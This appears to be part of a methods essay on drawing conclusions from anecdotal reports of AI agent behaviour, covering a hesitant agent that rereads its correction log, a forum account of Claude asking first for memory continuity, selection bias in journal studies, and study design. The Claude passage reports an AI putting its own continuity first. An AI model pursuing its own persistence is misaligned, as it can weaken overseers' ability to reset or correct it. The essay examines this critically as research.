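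### An agent that reread its own corrections

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI agents, each with its own job. Every agent reads its files at the start of a session and updates them at the end. Over some 20 sessions, one agent's status file had turned into a log of its mistakes, which the agent read before doing anything else. The person in charge had repeatedly complained that the agent seemed hesitant and defensive, and coaching hadn't helped.

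The report, written by one of the business's own AI agents, suggests a loop in which the agent makes a mistake, records the correction, reads a list of its failures at the start of the next session, behaves more tentatively and gets corrected again. This is plausible, since models tend to continue in the manner of the text they read. The report acknowledges that it describes only two agents, covers only problems that somebody caught and examined, and includes no controlled test of harm.

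The operator may have contributed to the behaviour. Someone who keeps telling an agent that it sounds defensive gives it a reason to explain itself, which can also sound defensive. The operator also judged whether the agent was hesitant, and may have noticed more hesitation after starting to look for it.

A hard job could explain both the log and the hesitation. If this agent had the hardest job, it would make more mistakes, collect more corrections and have good reason to be careful. Deleting the log would then either leave the hesitation in place or remove it along with some useful warnings. The report includes no measurements of the agent's hesitation before and after a change to the file.

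We also don't know how typical the agent was. The business measured every agent's session-state file, which is separate from the status log. Nine agents had files of 9 to 122 kilobytes, and three had files of 2 or 3 kilobytes. But the report doesn't compare the behaviour of all 12. If several agents with long records worked confidently, the diary would be a less convincing explanation. Relying on caught problems could also underestimate how often stale notes cause errors, because nobody counts the errors that go unnoticed.

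### A Claude that put continuity first

Sarah, a Claude user from Sweden, describes on the Effective Altruism Forum a two-month project to see what would happen if she gave Claude as much independence as possible. She reports that Claude's first wish, ahead of art or writing, was to carry more of itself from one session to the next. They built scripts that store what Claude considers important and load it into each new conversation. She concludes that continuity "matters to him in a way that goes beyond usefulness", because she hadn't suggested it.

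Sarah's observation is worth taking seriously as a report of what happened. She says she isn't trying to prove anything, and asks readers how to tell whether such behaviour is genuine or "shaped by the human involved".

The project could have influenced Claude to choose continuity without anyone telling it to. An invitation to become more independent prompts thought about what limits independence, and the loss of memory between sessions is an obvious limit. The post doesn't give the wording of the request. A different request, such as "choose something to make this afternoon", might have led to a different first choice.

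The scripts can't explain that first choice, because they didn't exist yet. They could explain why Claude kept returning to the subject. Later sessions read any stored note that continuity matters, so their choices aren't independent of the first.

Sarah also worked with Claude on dropping qualifiers such as "something like concern", which she suspects come from training. She found the resulting answers more consistent, specific and honest. A researcher could measure consistency and specificity, but a confident statement about an inner experience isn't more honest than a hedged one unless there is some way to check it. Dropping the qualifiers also removed the words Claude would have used to express doubt.

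The reported cases may also be unrepresentative, since people whose Claude asked for a better recipe index are unlikely to write a forum post about it. But Claude may choose continuity very often. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that messages spreading among agents often returned to persistence, so Claude's answer could be a habit of the model. Many users would then see the same answer, but its frequency wouldn't show that continuity matters to Claude.

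One could test this by starting 100 fresh sessions, mentioning independence in half of them, offering the same activities in random order, and recording the first choice.

A single well-documented case can show that a behavior is possible, which is enough to refute a claim that it never happens. Sarah's account is evidence that Claude can put continuity first in at least one setting, and a complete log would strengthen that evidence. Researchers can't infer from one case how often the behavior happens, and they can rarely infer why, because the request, the stored history and the model were all present at once and any of them could have contributed.

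### How striking entries inflate a rate

Suppose researchers start 100 agents and ask each to keep a journal for a month. Users abandon 40 of them before the final test. Twelve of the remaining 60 write a striking entry about having become a different agent. The researchers then test whether the behaviour of each of those 60 agents has changed.

| Agents | Number | Changed behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
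| Wrote a striking entry | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Wrote only ordinary entries | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Reached the final test | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Started the study | 100 | At least 12 | 12% to 52% |

A paper about the 12 most interesting journals would report that half of the agents changed, but the rate among all the agents tested was 20%. Among all the agents that started, including those abandoned, the rate could be from 12%, if none of the abandoned agents changed, to 52%, if all of them did.

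In this example, agents that wrote entries were four times as likely to have changed their behaviour, so choosing agents by their entries inflates the rate of behavioural change. If entries and behaviour were unrelated, choosing this way would not inflate that rate, but it would still make the entries look universal, because all 12 agents in the paper wrote one, compared with 12 of the 60 tested.

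The person who scores the behaviour can inflate the rate further. If they have read the striking entries and count two doubtful cases as showing the behaviour, the rate rises from 6 of 12 (50%) to 8 of 12 (67%).

### Enrolling and reporting every agent

An enrolment rule sets which agents a study includes before anyone knows how they will behave. The calligraphy business could enrol the next 20 agents it creates, whatever their jobs. A forum could ask users to register their agents before the first conversation and report back after a month, even if nothing interesting happened. The rule also has to cover agents that crash, stop early or lose their files.

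Rules for excluding data belong in the same plan. For the second experiment in *Layered Mutability*, Tallam planned to drop any pair of responses for which the denominator of the hysteresis ratio was practically zero. No pair met that condition, so all 30 values for each model and measure stayed in. Each time Ding and colleagues added a group of models to their panel, they wrote a separate plan before collecting data. They reported all 23 results, including three slightly negative gaps, and marked one model as a pilot because they had tested it at only one point in the session.

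A complete count includes every agent at every stage. For MicroVerse, a table could show, for each character and run, how many agents started, survived long enough to reflect, reflected without making a change, and revised their profiles. Readers could then see whether a character rarely revised its profile because it kept its values or because it often died before it could reflect. Researchers who print the most striking journal entries should also print a few chosen at random.

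Coders shouldn't know which condition a reply came from. In ContextEcho, the judge model saw only the question and the answer. For the hesitant agent, someone outside the business could rate sessions run with and without the log, in random order. Replies that mention the log can reveal the condition, so it's useful to ask the coder to guess it. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding failed.

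Researchers need to repeat the work with new characters and models. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis could write a second MicroVerse cast without reformed enforcers or cult leaders. Testing a small and a large model from each of several companies would be more informative than testing five small ones, since the effect of size seems to differ between companies. If the newest models cost too much for the full design, researchers can run only a few characters on them, as long as they choose those characters before seeing how the characters behaved on the cheaper model.
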